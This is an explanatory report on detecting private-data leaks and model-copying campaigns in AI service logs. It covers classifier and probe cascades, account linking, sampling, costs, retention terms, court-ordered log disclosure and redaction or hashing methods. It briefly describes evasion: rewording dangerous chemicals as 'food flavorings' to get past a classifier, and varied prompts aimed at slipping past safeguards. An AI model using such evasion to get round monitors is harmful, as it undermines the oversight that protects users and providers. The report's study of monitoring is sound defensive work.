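| One | 270 | About 3 million | 0.009% |
| Two | 243 | About 3,000 | 7.5% |
| Three | 219 | About 3 | 99% |

Adding the second check raises the number of missed leaks from 30 to 81. The expected benefit also assumes that the checks make independent errors, so that a harmless output wrongly flagged by the first check is no more likely than any other harmless output to be wrongly flagged by the second. Real checks often make the same mistakes. For example, a programming tutorial might contain the dummy card number 4111 1111 1111 1111 and call it a card number. The number has the right format and passes the checksum, and a trained recogniser will probably flag it too because of the words around it.

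If the second check repeats 1% of the first one's false alarms instead of 0.1%, 30,000 false alarms remain and precision falls from 7.5% to 0.8%. If it repeats half of them, 1.5 million remain and the second check helps very little. Shared misses are less of a problem, because if both checks miss the same 30 leaks, the other 270 all reach the reviewer.

The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence. For example, after a recogniser flags the dummy card number, a program could search for it in the company's customer files. The program would find no match and could drop the alert, however convincing the number looked.

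### Testing the premises

People can read almost none of such a log. At 30 seconds per output, 100 reviewers working eight hours a day would get through 96,000 outputs, or 0.003% of the total. Reading everything would take over 3 million reviewers. But if a program searches the log, the number of reviewers limits only how many alerts the service can handle.

False alarms grow with log volume, but true alarms grow just as fast, so precision stays the same. Alerts are unreliable because leaks are rare, whatever the size of the log. A service with 3 million outputs a day and the same rates would raise about 3,000 false alarms a day and find a leak roughly every four days, so its precision would also be 0.009%. The larger service would need a thousand times as many reviewers, but it would probably have far more revenue to pay them.

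The false-positive rate also depends on what the program is looking for. For half of the alerts in the example to be real, the program could wrongly flag only about one innocent output in 11 million. The recognisers of names and addresses described earlier raise false alarms far more often than this. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector had reached this rate would require running it on about 33 million innocent outputs without a single false alarm. However, a search for a known key of 20 random letters could run on every output for years without finding an accidental match, so the base-rate problem hardly affects searches of this kind.

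Nobody knows whether leaks are as rare as one in 10 million, and they aren't spread evenly over time. Suppose a fault in an assistant's memory puts another user's notes into one answer in 1,000 for an hour. The service produces 125 million outputs in that hour, including 125,000 leaks. The same program would flag 112,500 of the leaks along with about 125,000 outputs without leaks, so nearly half of the alerts would be real. Staff could notice the fault without opening any alerts, because the number per hour would have almost doubled.

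Log volume mainly limits the detection of isolated leaks that only a general-purpose check could find. It is much less of an obstacle to detecting known secrets, or faults that cause many leaks at once.

### Two-stage classifiers and probes

Putting a cheap check before an expensive one also saves money. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic tried out on live traffic. The system is designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so its error rates may not carry over to detecting private data leaks or model copying.

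A constitutional classifier is a model trained on artificial examples, which another model generates from a "constitution" of rules about what is allowed. Anthropic says the first generation added 23.7% to compute use. It checked prompts and answers separately, and attackers got around it by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the answer seem harmless without the prompt. A newer classifier checked the answer together with the prompt, so it was harder to fool, but it used 50% more compute than the old system.

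Cunningham and colleagues then added a smaller classifier, which needs about a third of the compute, and sent only the exchanges it flagged, about 10% of the traffic, to the larger one. If the larger classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, checking 100 exchanges now takes 43 units instead of 100, with 33 for the first stage and 10 for the second. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag only sends the exchange to the larger classifier, which the user never notices.

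The first stage accounts for 77% of the computation in this arrangement, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe. For every token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and a high total suggests harmful content. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

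A single odd token can score high enough to block an innocent answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the score over 16 neighbouring tokens during training. In the finished system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the classifier. A weighted average of their scores then determines the outcome.

| System | Computing cost, compared with the first | Live queries flagged | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
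|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 9 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5 |

Anthropic says the finished system needs roughly 1% extra computation. It also contrasts the system's 0.05% flag rate with 0.38% for the original classifiers, but the older design in this comparison flagged only 0.073%, and two of the systems without a probe flagged less than the finished one. The clearest gain from the probe is therefore the reduction in computation. The fall from 9 weaknesses to 5 could easily be chance, because the testers found only one weakness in 198,000 attempts on the finished system.

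At 3 billion outputs a day, such a system would send 165 million to the second stage and flag 1.5 million. Anthropic's system can block the flagged outputs automatically. If a leak detector flagged as many and left the decision to human reviewers, the reviewers would still have far too many outputs to read.

Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier agree less with each other than two classifiers do, which is what a second check needs. They measured this on attempted attacks, so the result suggests that the probe and the classifier miss different attacks. It doesn't show whether they raise the same false alarms, and precision depends on that.

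A probe might detect that a model is writing out a password, but the activations would not show whether the reader is allowed to have it, because that depends on records outside the model. A probe would also do little against copying that uses ordinary questions. Attempts to extract hidden reasoning are more like the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues studied, and Anthropic already uses a two-stage classifier against them.

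Only whoever runs the model has access to its activations, so the insurer that rents a model through an API can't use a probe. Ordinary logs don't include activations either, so a provider that wanted to probe last month's outputs would have to run the model over them again. The provider could avoid this by running the probe as the model writes each output and storing the score, a single number, with the output.

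### Campaigns within linked accounts

A copying campaign can be a small share of a service's traffic and still make up most of the traffic from a certain group of accounts. In the earlier example, 16 million exchanges over 100 days came to 0.16% of a large service's traffic, so a random sample of 1,000 requests would include one or two from the campaign. If the provider correctly linked the campaign's accounts, and 80% of their requests were for copying, a random sample of 1,000 requests from this group would include about 800. Linking the accounts would raise the base rate by a factor of 500 without any improvement in the detector.

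The provider still has to choose which groups to investigate. Suppose it has 100,000 groups with enough traffic to test, and 20 of them are campaigns. If the campaigns produce most of the traffic in their groups, the detector that Liu and colleagues tested would raise 20 true alerts and about 300 false ones, given its false-positive rate of 0.3%. Only about 6% of the alerts would be correct, but a small team could investigate 320 groups. Khilar measured a false-positive rate of 11.6% for the same method on traffic that changed over time. At that rate, there would be about 11,600 false alerts, which is too many for a small team to investigate.

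Grouping can also make weak evidence useful. Suppose that 2% of the answers a copier collects are marks out of ten, compared with 1% of answers in general. A mark in one output is almost no evidence of copying. But in 100,000 outputs from one group, the provider would expect about 1,000 marks from ordinary traffic, give or take about 30, and about 2,000 from a copier, a difference far larger than chance would produce. An honest company that grades homework would also stand out, so the provider would still have to find out what the marks were for.

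### Reading a sample

An operator that can't check everything might check a random sample. This works very differently for leaks and for campaigns. If the operator reads 1% of outputs, it has a 1% chance of reading any particular leak. A copier's account with 667 requests gives it 667 chances:

1 − 0.99^667 ≈ 0.999, or 99.9%

| Share of outputs read | Chance of reading a particular leak | Chance of reading at least one request from the account | Requests read from a campaign of 16 million |
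|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 99.9% | 160,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 49% | 16,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 6% | 1,600 |
| 0.003% (100 reviewers) | 0.003% | 2% | About 500 |

In a service with 3 billion outputs a day, a 1% sample is 30 million outputs a day, so programs would have to do most of the reading. The 100 reviewers from the earlier example could read only the sample in the last row, but they would still see about 500 requests from the campaign while it lasted.

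A reader may see one of the copier's requests without recognising it, because each of the 500 might be a reasonable question about code or tax, scattered among millions of others. Suppose a reader finds one in 100 of the copier's requests suspicious. A 1% sample then lowers the chance of suspecting the account from 99.9% to about 6%. If readers find ordinary requests suspicious just as often, their suspicions do not help distinguish the copier from other users.

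Sampling whole accounts would be better. A 1% sample would include about 240 of the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February accusations, and a reader would see all the requests from each one together. OpenAI used a 0.1% sample of users to study how ChatGPT use changes over time, and a sample of that size would include about 24 of them. But it would leave out nearly all the accounts that share payment cards or network addresses with those 24, so the provider should search for those links across every account. This is practical because payment and network records contain far less data than the logged text.

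If one output in 10 million is a leak, the 100 reviewers would see one about every 104 days, so they could hardly measure how often leaks occur. A fault that affected one output in 1,000 would appear in their sample about 96 times a day, which is often enough to measure its frequency quite well.

### Before delivery or hours later

Suppose an assistant is about to give a user another team's working password. In a separate case, someone is copying a model by collecting 16 million of its answers at a steady rate over 30 days. The table shows what a service could still prevent in each case.

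| When the service acts | The leaked password | The month-long campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | Nobody receives it | The first request looks ordinary, so there is nothing to act on |
| After six hours | The user has had it for six hours | The copier has 133,000 answers, or 0.8% |
| After one day | The user has had it for a day | The copier has 533,000 answers, or 3% |
| After ten days | The user has had it for ten days | The copier has 5.3 million answers, or 33% |

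Even a five-minute delay in detecting the leaked password may be too long if the recipient is a program that tries every password it receives. Late detection still limits the damage, because the owner can then change the password. The owner also has to search the login records from the period of the delay to see whether anyone used it, so a six-hour delay means six hours of records to search.

Blocking outputs before delivery harms users when the detector makes a mistake. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the service would block 3 million harmless answers a day. It could limit the harm by masking only the suspicious string and delivering the rest. It could also block automatically only when an output matches a known secret, and leave less certain cases for later review.

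Six hours hardly matter against the campaign if closing the accounts stops it. Grouping accounts affects detection speed far more. The campaign sends about 22,000 requests an hour, so if the provider has linked all the accounts, a window of 1,500 requests fills in about four minutes. Each of the 24,000 accounts sends only about 22 requests a day, so if the provider judges them separately, a window takes 68 days to fill, which is more than a month after the campaign ends.

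### What checking costs

On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Suppose an operator uses Luna to check its outputs, and each check takes 1,000 input tokens for the instructions, prompt and answer, and 10 output tokens for the verdict. A thousand checks then cost about 21 cents.

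Checking 3 billion outputs a day with Luna would cost about $636,000 a day, or $232 million a year. If a cheap first stage passed only 5.5% of them to Luna, the bill for Luna would fall to about $13 million a year. A provider that used its own model would pay only the running costs, which are presumably lower than the price it charges. These estimates assume 1,000 tokens per exchange, but many exchanges are much longer. At Luna's input price, reading all 46 trillion of Google's daily API tokens would cost about $9 million.

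Human review can cost far more. Assume that a reviewer costs $30 an hour and needs two minutes per alert, so that each alert costs $1. These are the daily figures for the service with 3 billion outputs:

| | Alerts | Reviewers on eight-hour days | Cost of review | Cost per leak found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 3 million | 12,500 | $3 million | About $11,000 |
| Two checks, with 10% of false alarms shared | 300,000 | 1,250 | $300,000 | About $1,200 |
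| Two checks with independent errors | 3,243 | 14 | $3,243 | $13 |

A second check that makes different mistakes is therefore worth a lot of money. Running Luna on the first check's 3 million alerts would cost only about $640 a day at full price.

A reviewer can dismiss a dummy card number in two minutes, but a real leak takes longer because someone has to work out who received the data and whom to notify. If that takes two hours, the 243 real leaks need 486 hours of work a day, while the false alarms need only 100. With good enough detectors, most of the work would be handling real leaks.

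Investigating suspected campaigns also takes time. At four hours per group, investigating the 320 groups in the earlier example would take 1,280 hours and cost about $38,000. At Khilar's false-positive rate, the investigations would cost about $1.4 million.

### What a small deployer can afford

Volume is not a serious obstacle for a company the size of the insurer. Suppose its assistant gives 10,000 answers a day. At the prices above, Luna could check all of them for about $2 a day. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would raise ten false alarms a day, which one employee could review in 20 minutes. The employee could also read a random 1% of the answers in another 50 minutes.

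The rarity of leaks still limits detection. If one answer in 10 million were a leak, the employee would dismiss ten false alarms a day for about three years before seeing a real one, and would probably have stopped paying attention by then. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research on how large numbers of alarms burden analysts and make a detector less usable. But the insurer's assistant handles private claims all day, so its leaks may be much more common. If one answer in 10,000 were a leak, the employee would see a real one almost every day, and about 8% of the alerts would be real.

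The insurer can improve on this without buying a better detector. It could compare each answer with the customer's permissions, which could remove many false alarms before the employee sees them. It could also block its own passwords and keys from answers before delivery, which needs only a list and works at night when nobody is reviewing alerts. But no amount of spending would let it look for a campaign spread across the provider's other customers.

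## Missing logs and logs that leak

A detector can search outputs only if someone stored them, and companies have good reasons not to. A log complete enough to prove a leak also contains a copy of all the sensitive data that passed through the service.

Suppose the insurer's assistant gives 10,000 answers a day and the insurer keeps every exchange for 30 days. The log then holds 300,000 exchanges. If one answer in 10,000 is a leak, 30 of these exchanges are leaks and the other 299,970 contain details that reached the right person. Each claims handler can open only her own cases in the claims system, but an engineer looking for a software fault in the log can read details from all of them. The log lets the insurer investigate the 30 leaks, but if the log itself leaked, it would expose far more details than they did.

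### GitLab's rule

GitLab, a platform for writing and storing code, keeps little text from its AI features. Its guide *LLM logging* tells GitLab developers not to log user inputs, or complete prompts that contain user data, without explicit permission. The software still records that someone used an AI feature and which component handled the request. A switch turns on fuller logging, and staff can set it for particular users on GitLab.com.

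Suppose a programmer reports on Wednesday that the assistant showed her another company's access key on Monday. Under this rule, GitLab's staff could confirm that she used the assistant, but not what it told her or whose key it was. They could turn on fuller logging for her account and ask her to repeat the question, but the model might answer differently.

The rule also prevents searches that nobody thought of at the time. If a customer discovers in June that a password has leaked, GitLab can't search May's answers for it. It also couldn't compare the wording or subjects of requests from different accounts.

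### How long three providers keep text

Large providers keep text from their APIs, usually for about a month. The table gives the terms for business customers, taken from OpenAI's *Your data*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

| Service | Usual retention for detecting abuse | If the provider suspects abuse |
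|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
| Anthropic's API | Up to 30 days | Flagged text for up to 2 years, classifier scores for up to 7 |
| Most of Google's own models on Google Cloud | None | Prompts for up to 90 days |
| The strongest Anthropic and OpenAI models on Google Cloud | All prompts and answers for up to 30 days | No separate period given |

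Anthropic's terms are not entirely consistent. Its *API and data retention* says that the company doesn't retain conversations by default, except for its most capable models. A customer that needs to know which terms apply should check its contract.

For most of its own models, Google mentions logging only the prompts, so its log might show that someone asked for a password but not whether the model gave one. Google also by default exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from this logging.

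OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers after replying. Both companies make exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that staff can review them. It can also withdraw the arrangement for particular models, with written notice to the customer, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic may keep flagged exchanges for up to two years.

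A month is shorter than some known copying campaigns. Anthropic counted Alibaba's exchanges over about three months. If a provider didn't notice such a campaign until its last day, a 30-day log would contain only the last third, plus anything a classifier had flagged earlier. An account that sends six requests a day would never have enough in the log to fill a window of 1,500 requests.

Anthropic may keep a classifier's score for an exchange longer than the text itself. If it flags an exchange in December 2026, it may keep the text until December 2028 and the score until December 2033. Once the text is deleted, an investigator could see that the classifier had found the exchange suspicious but could not check whether it was right.

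### Logs that the customer holds

Since June 2026, Anthropic has required customers of its most capable models to accept at least 30 days of data retention. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. *Covered Models*, also from Anthropic, lists six models under this rule, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

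Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found the requirement hard to accept. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative in August. The customer keeps the text on its own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. OpenAI's programs look for patterns across related exchanges, and its staff receive only the type and severity of any problem. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule, but in September Anthropic announced a similar system.

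Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes that system. Customers can store the log in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software searches recent traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends alerts for the customer's own staff to review. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available later in the autumn and offered eligible customers zero data retention on its Fable models in the meantime.

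Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's stolen API key, the bank wants to know and can check which of its employees should have been working at the time. The bank is also the right company to investigate an answer that went to the wrong employee. But if a customer is secretly training a rival model on the answers, the alert goes to the suspect. Anthropic's examples of what the system looks for include cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, but not distillation. The risk may be small among large banks, whose identity Anthropic knows, but it would be much greater if the system were open to anyone.

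Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), argues that zero data retention shifts the burden of keeping evidence to the customer. He is right that an alert can't replace the evidence, because a provider that knows only the category of a problem can't judge a customer's appeal unless the customer hands over the text. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists appeals among their unsolved problems in *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

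### Requests that no single company sees together

Even when somebody keeps the text, the records of one campaign or one leak may be in several companies' logs.

| Arrangement | Who can keep the text | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | The deployer | The deployer can't see similar requests from other customers, and the provider can't go back to the text |
| Model rented through a cloud platform | The deployer and the cloud company | The cloud company can't see requests that reach the model by other routes |
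| Access through a reseller | The reseller and the provider | The provider may not know who the reseller's users are |
| Model on the customer's own machines | The customer | The model's developer sees nothing |

Amazon handles the data from requests to Claude made through Amazon Bedrock, its cloud platform for models from several developers. Anthropic says the text retained under its 30-day rule also stays with Amazon. The arrangement on Google's platform is less clear. Anthropic says the data stays there, while Google Cloud says customers using Claude Fable 5 must agree to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Both statements can be true if Anthropic analyses the data where Google stores it.

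Suppose a copier opens 100 accounts with Anthropic, 100 with Amazon and 100 with Google, and each account sends 20 requests a day. Each company can find at most 2,000 of the 6,000 daily requests in its own log. To connect the three groups of accounts, the companies would have to share payment details or network addresses, or compare prompts.

A customer may also be wrong about what its platform keeps. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that customers must take specific steps in several areas to achieve zero retention. If they miss one, the platform may still hold text they believe is gone.

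Ordinary users have the least choice about whether their chats are kept. Zero data retention has never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. On its consumer plans, Anthropic deletes a chat from its storage within 30 days of the user deleting it, but may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years if the user has allowed training. The fullest logs are therefore often of private individuals' conversations with a model.

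### ChatGPT's logs in court

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training models on their articles without permission. In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) describes the court's orders as a sign of growing tension between AI transparency and data privacy. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, according to TechRound.

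The publishers then wanted to examine the logs. OpenAI had tens of billions, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). It offered to search them itself for conversations that involved the publishers' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the magistrate judge rejected this proposal. On 5 January 2026, a district judge upheld her orders requiring OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed.

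In March, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter that blocks copies of books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversations. They also accused it of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

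The 20 million conversations have provided a rare measurement from a real log. OpenAI told the court in October that its expert found 24 instances of verbatim copying in them, and that the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). At that rate of 1.2 instances per million, 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000.

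OpenAI benefits from a low count, and a search for verbatim copies misses altered ones. A filter would also have removed exact copies from any conversations after OpenAI introduced it, so the 88 million older logs should be a better test. Removing identifying details may also have lowered the count, because news articles are full of names and deleting one from a copied paragraph breaks the match.

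*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on 2 November. Whatever the court decides about the articles, the case has already exposed users' conversations to people they never expected to read them. Businesses ask for zero data retention partly because a court can't order a company to produce text that nobody stored.

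### When outsiders read the log

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open one of DeepSeek's databases without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

Like the theft of weight files, this exposure would have left no trace in the outputs. To detect it, DeepSeek would have needed a separate record of who had opened the log. Anthropic keeps such a record for the text it retains under its 30-day rule, and says reviewers can't suppress or change the entries.

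Users can also expose their own logs. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials in 315,320 blocks of hidden reasoning from session logs that people had shared publicly.

### Legal duties to delete and to keep

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary, but it doesn't set a number of days. The insurer could probably justify keeping full text for a month to investigate leaks if few employees could read it. It would have a much weaker case for keeping ten years of conversations just in case they prove useful.

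But the GDPR gives the insurer a reason to keep some evidence. After most data breaches, a company has to tell the regulator what happened and, where possible, roughly how many people were affected. If the risk to those people is high, the company must tell them too. An insurer with no record of who received which answer might have to warn every customer, even if the leak affected only three.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The companies that supply and use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A system that sets prices for life or health insurance is high-risk, but an assistant that only tells customers the status of their claims probably isn't.

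These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and insurance pricing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The conflict between the two laws is limited, because the AI Act generally requires a record of events, not the full text of every answer. A company could delete the text after 30 days and keep times, model versions, document identifiers and alerts for six months. A company that rents its model can't rely on the provider for these records, because the provider may keep its own log for only 30 days.

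### Evidence without the text

Suppose an AI assistant at a software firm tells an employee, "Connect as reports_admin with the password Quartz-Heron-58." The password belongs to the payments team, and the employee isn't allowed to have it. The table shows what the firm's log would contain under four methods of keeping evidence without storing the full text.

| Method | What the log contains |
|---|---|
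| Redaction | "Connect as [USER] with the password [PASSWORD]." |
| Check against hashes of known secrets | "Matched secret 417, owned by the payments team" |
| Stored vector | A list of numbers similar to those for other answers about database logins |
| Aggregate summary | "Employees ask for help connecting to databases: 1,240 conversations" |

### Redaction

Redaction has removed the password, which was the only proof of the leak in this case. A reviewer can see that the assistant wrote something that looked like a password, but it could have been the employee's own, a dummy from a manual, or one the model made up. The payments team doesn't know to change its password. If the firm searches the log for "Quartz-Heron-58" a week later, it will find nothing and may wrongly conclude that the password never leaked.

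The same happens with personal details. Redaction would turn the earlier answer about the surveyor's visits into "[PERSON] will be there on [DATE], straight after visiting [PERSON] at [ADDRESS]". A reviewer could guess that the second person was a neighbour, but not which one, so the insurer wouldn't know whom to notify.

Redaction also leaves a good deal of private data behind. OpenAI offers its Privacy Filter for redaction, and *OpenAI Privacy Filter Redacts Personal Data Before AI Processing* mentions logs among the texts organisations process. In Uppala's tests, the filter missed some personal data and removed a lot of harmless text that a reviewer might need.

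The firm can keep more evidence by replacing each secret with a keyed hash instead of a general label. A keyed hash is a short code calculated from both the secret and a key that the firm stores elsewhere. The log would read "[PASSWORD a91f7c]". If the payments team asks whether its password, "Quartz-Heron-58", has leaked, the firm can hash it with the same key and search the log for a match.

A keyed hash is safer than an ordinary one because an ordinary hash of a short secret is easy to reverse. The first six digits of a 16-digit card number usually identify the issuer, and the last digit follows from the others by the Luhn test. That leaves nine unknown digits, or a billion possibilities, which a modern graphics card can try within seconds. With a keyed hash, a thief would need the key as well as the log.

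### Hashes of known secrets

The firm could compare each answer with a list of hashed secrets before delivery and log only the result, so that it stores no part of the answer. This would identify the password and its owner. But the check finds only secrets that were on the list that day. If the payments team had forgotten to register its password, the log would show no match, and nobody could repeat the check later. A single wrong character also produces a completely different hash, so the check would miss "Quartz-Heron-59".

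Hashes can also represent longer passages. For one restricted version of Gemini, Google Cloud says it may create "anonymized shingles" from customers' prompts and answers. Google doesn't define the term there, but shingles are usually short overlapping runs of words. With runs of five, "the surveyor will visit on Tuesday morning" has three:

1. the surveyor will visit on
2. surveyor will visit on Tuesday
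3. will visit on Tuesday morning

An operator can hash each run of consecutive words in an answer, delete the text, and still check months later whether a particular document appeared there word for word. It can also notice that hundreds of accounts share the same unusual template. But changing one word, such as "visit" to "come", alters every run that contains it, so these hashes miss reworded copies, as any exact search does.

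### Stored vectors

The traffic detector that Liu and colleagues tested needs only the embeddings (vectors) of the prompts, so a provider could delete the prompts and still look for copying. The provider couldn't use embeddings to prove that a password had leaked, because two answers that differ only in the password have very similar embeddings.

Embedding vectors aren't anonymous either. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) reports reconstructing 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings, and recovering patients' full names from the embeddings of clinical notes. If an operator deletes the text but keeps the vectors, a stolen vector file could still disclose much of that text, so the file needs the same protection as the text.

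### Clio

Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, produces summaries of how people use Claude. It works in four steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. The system groups similar summaries by comparing their embeddings.
3. A model gives each group a title and description.
4. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

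These steps protect privacy by removing the information someone would need to investigate a single leak. If one person receives a stranger's medical record, the first step should remove the name and the fourth should discard any unusual details that remain. A fault that showed 50,000 people the wrong records might still appear, perhaps as a group of users complaining about unfamiliar data.

Clio is more useful for finding campaigns. Anthropic used it to discover a network of automated accounts generating spam to influence search engines, although many of their conversations looked harmless individually. A copying campaign with narrow, repetitive prompts could also form a visible group. A campaign that covered as many subjects as ordinary users do would be spread across thousands of groups and probably wouldn't stand out in any of them.

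To close the accounts behind a suspicious group of conversations, Anthropic has to be able to identify those accounts, so the summary can't be purely anonymous. Anthropic therefore lets only authorised staff see the results of its safety investigations. Clio also needs access to conversations to summarise them, and in 2024 Anthropic excluded some customers with zero data retention from the analysis.
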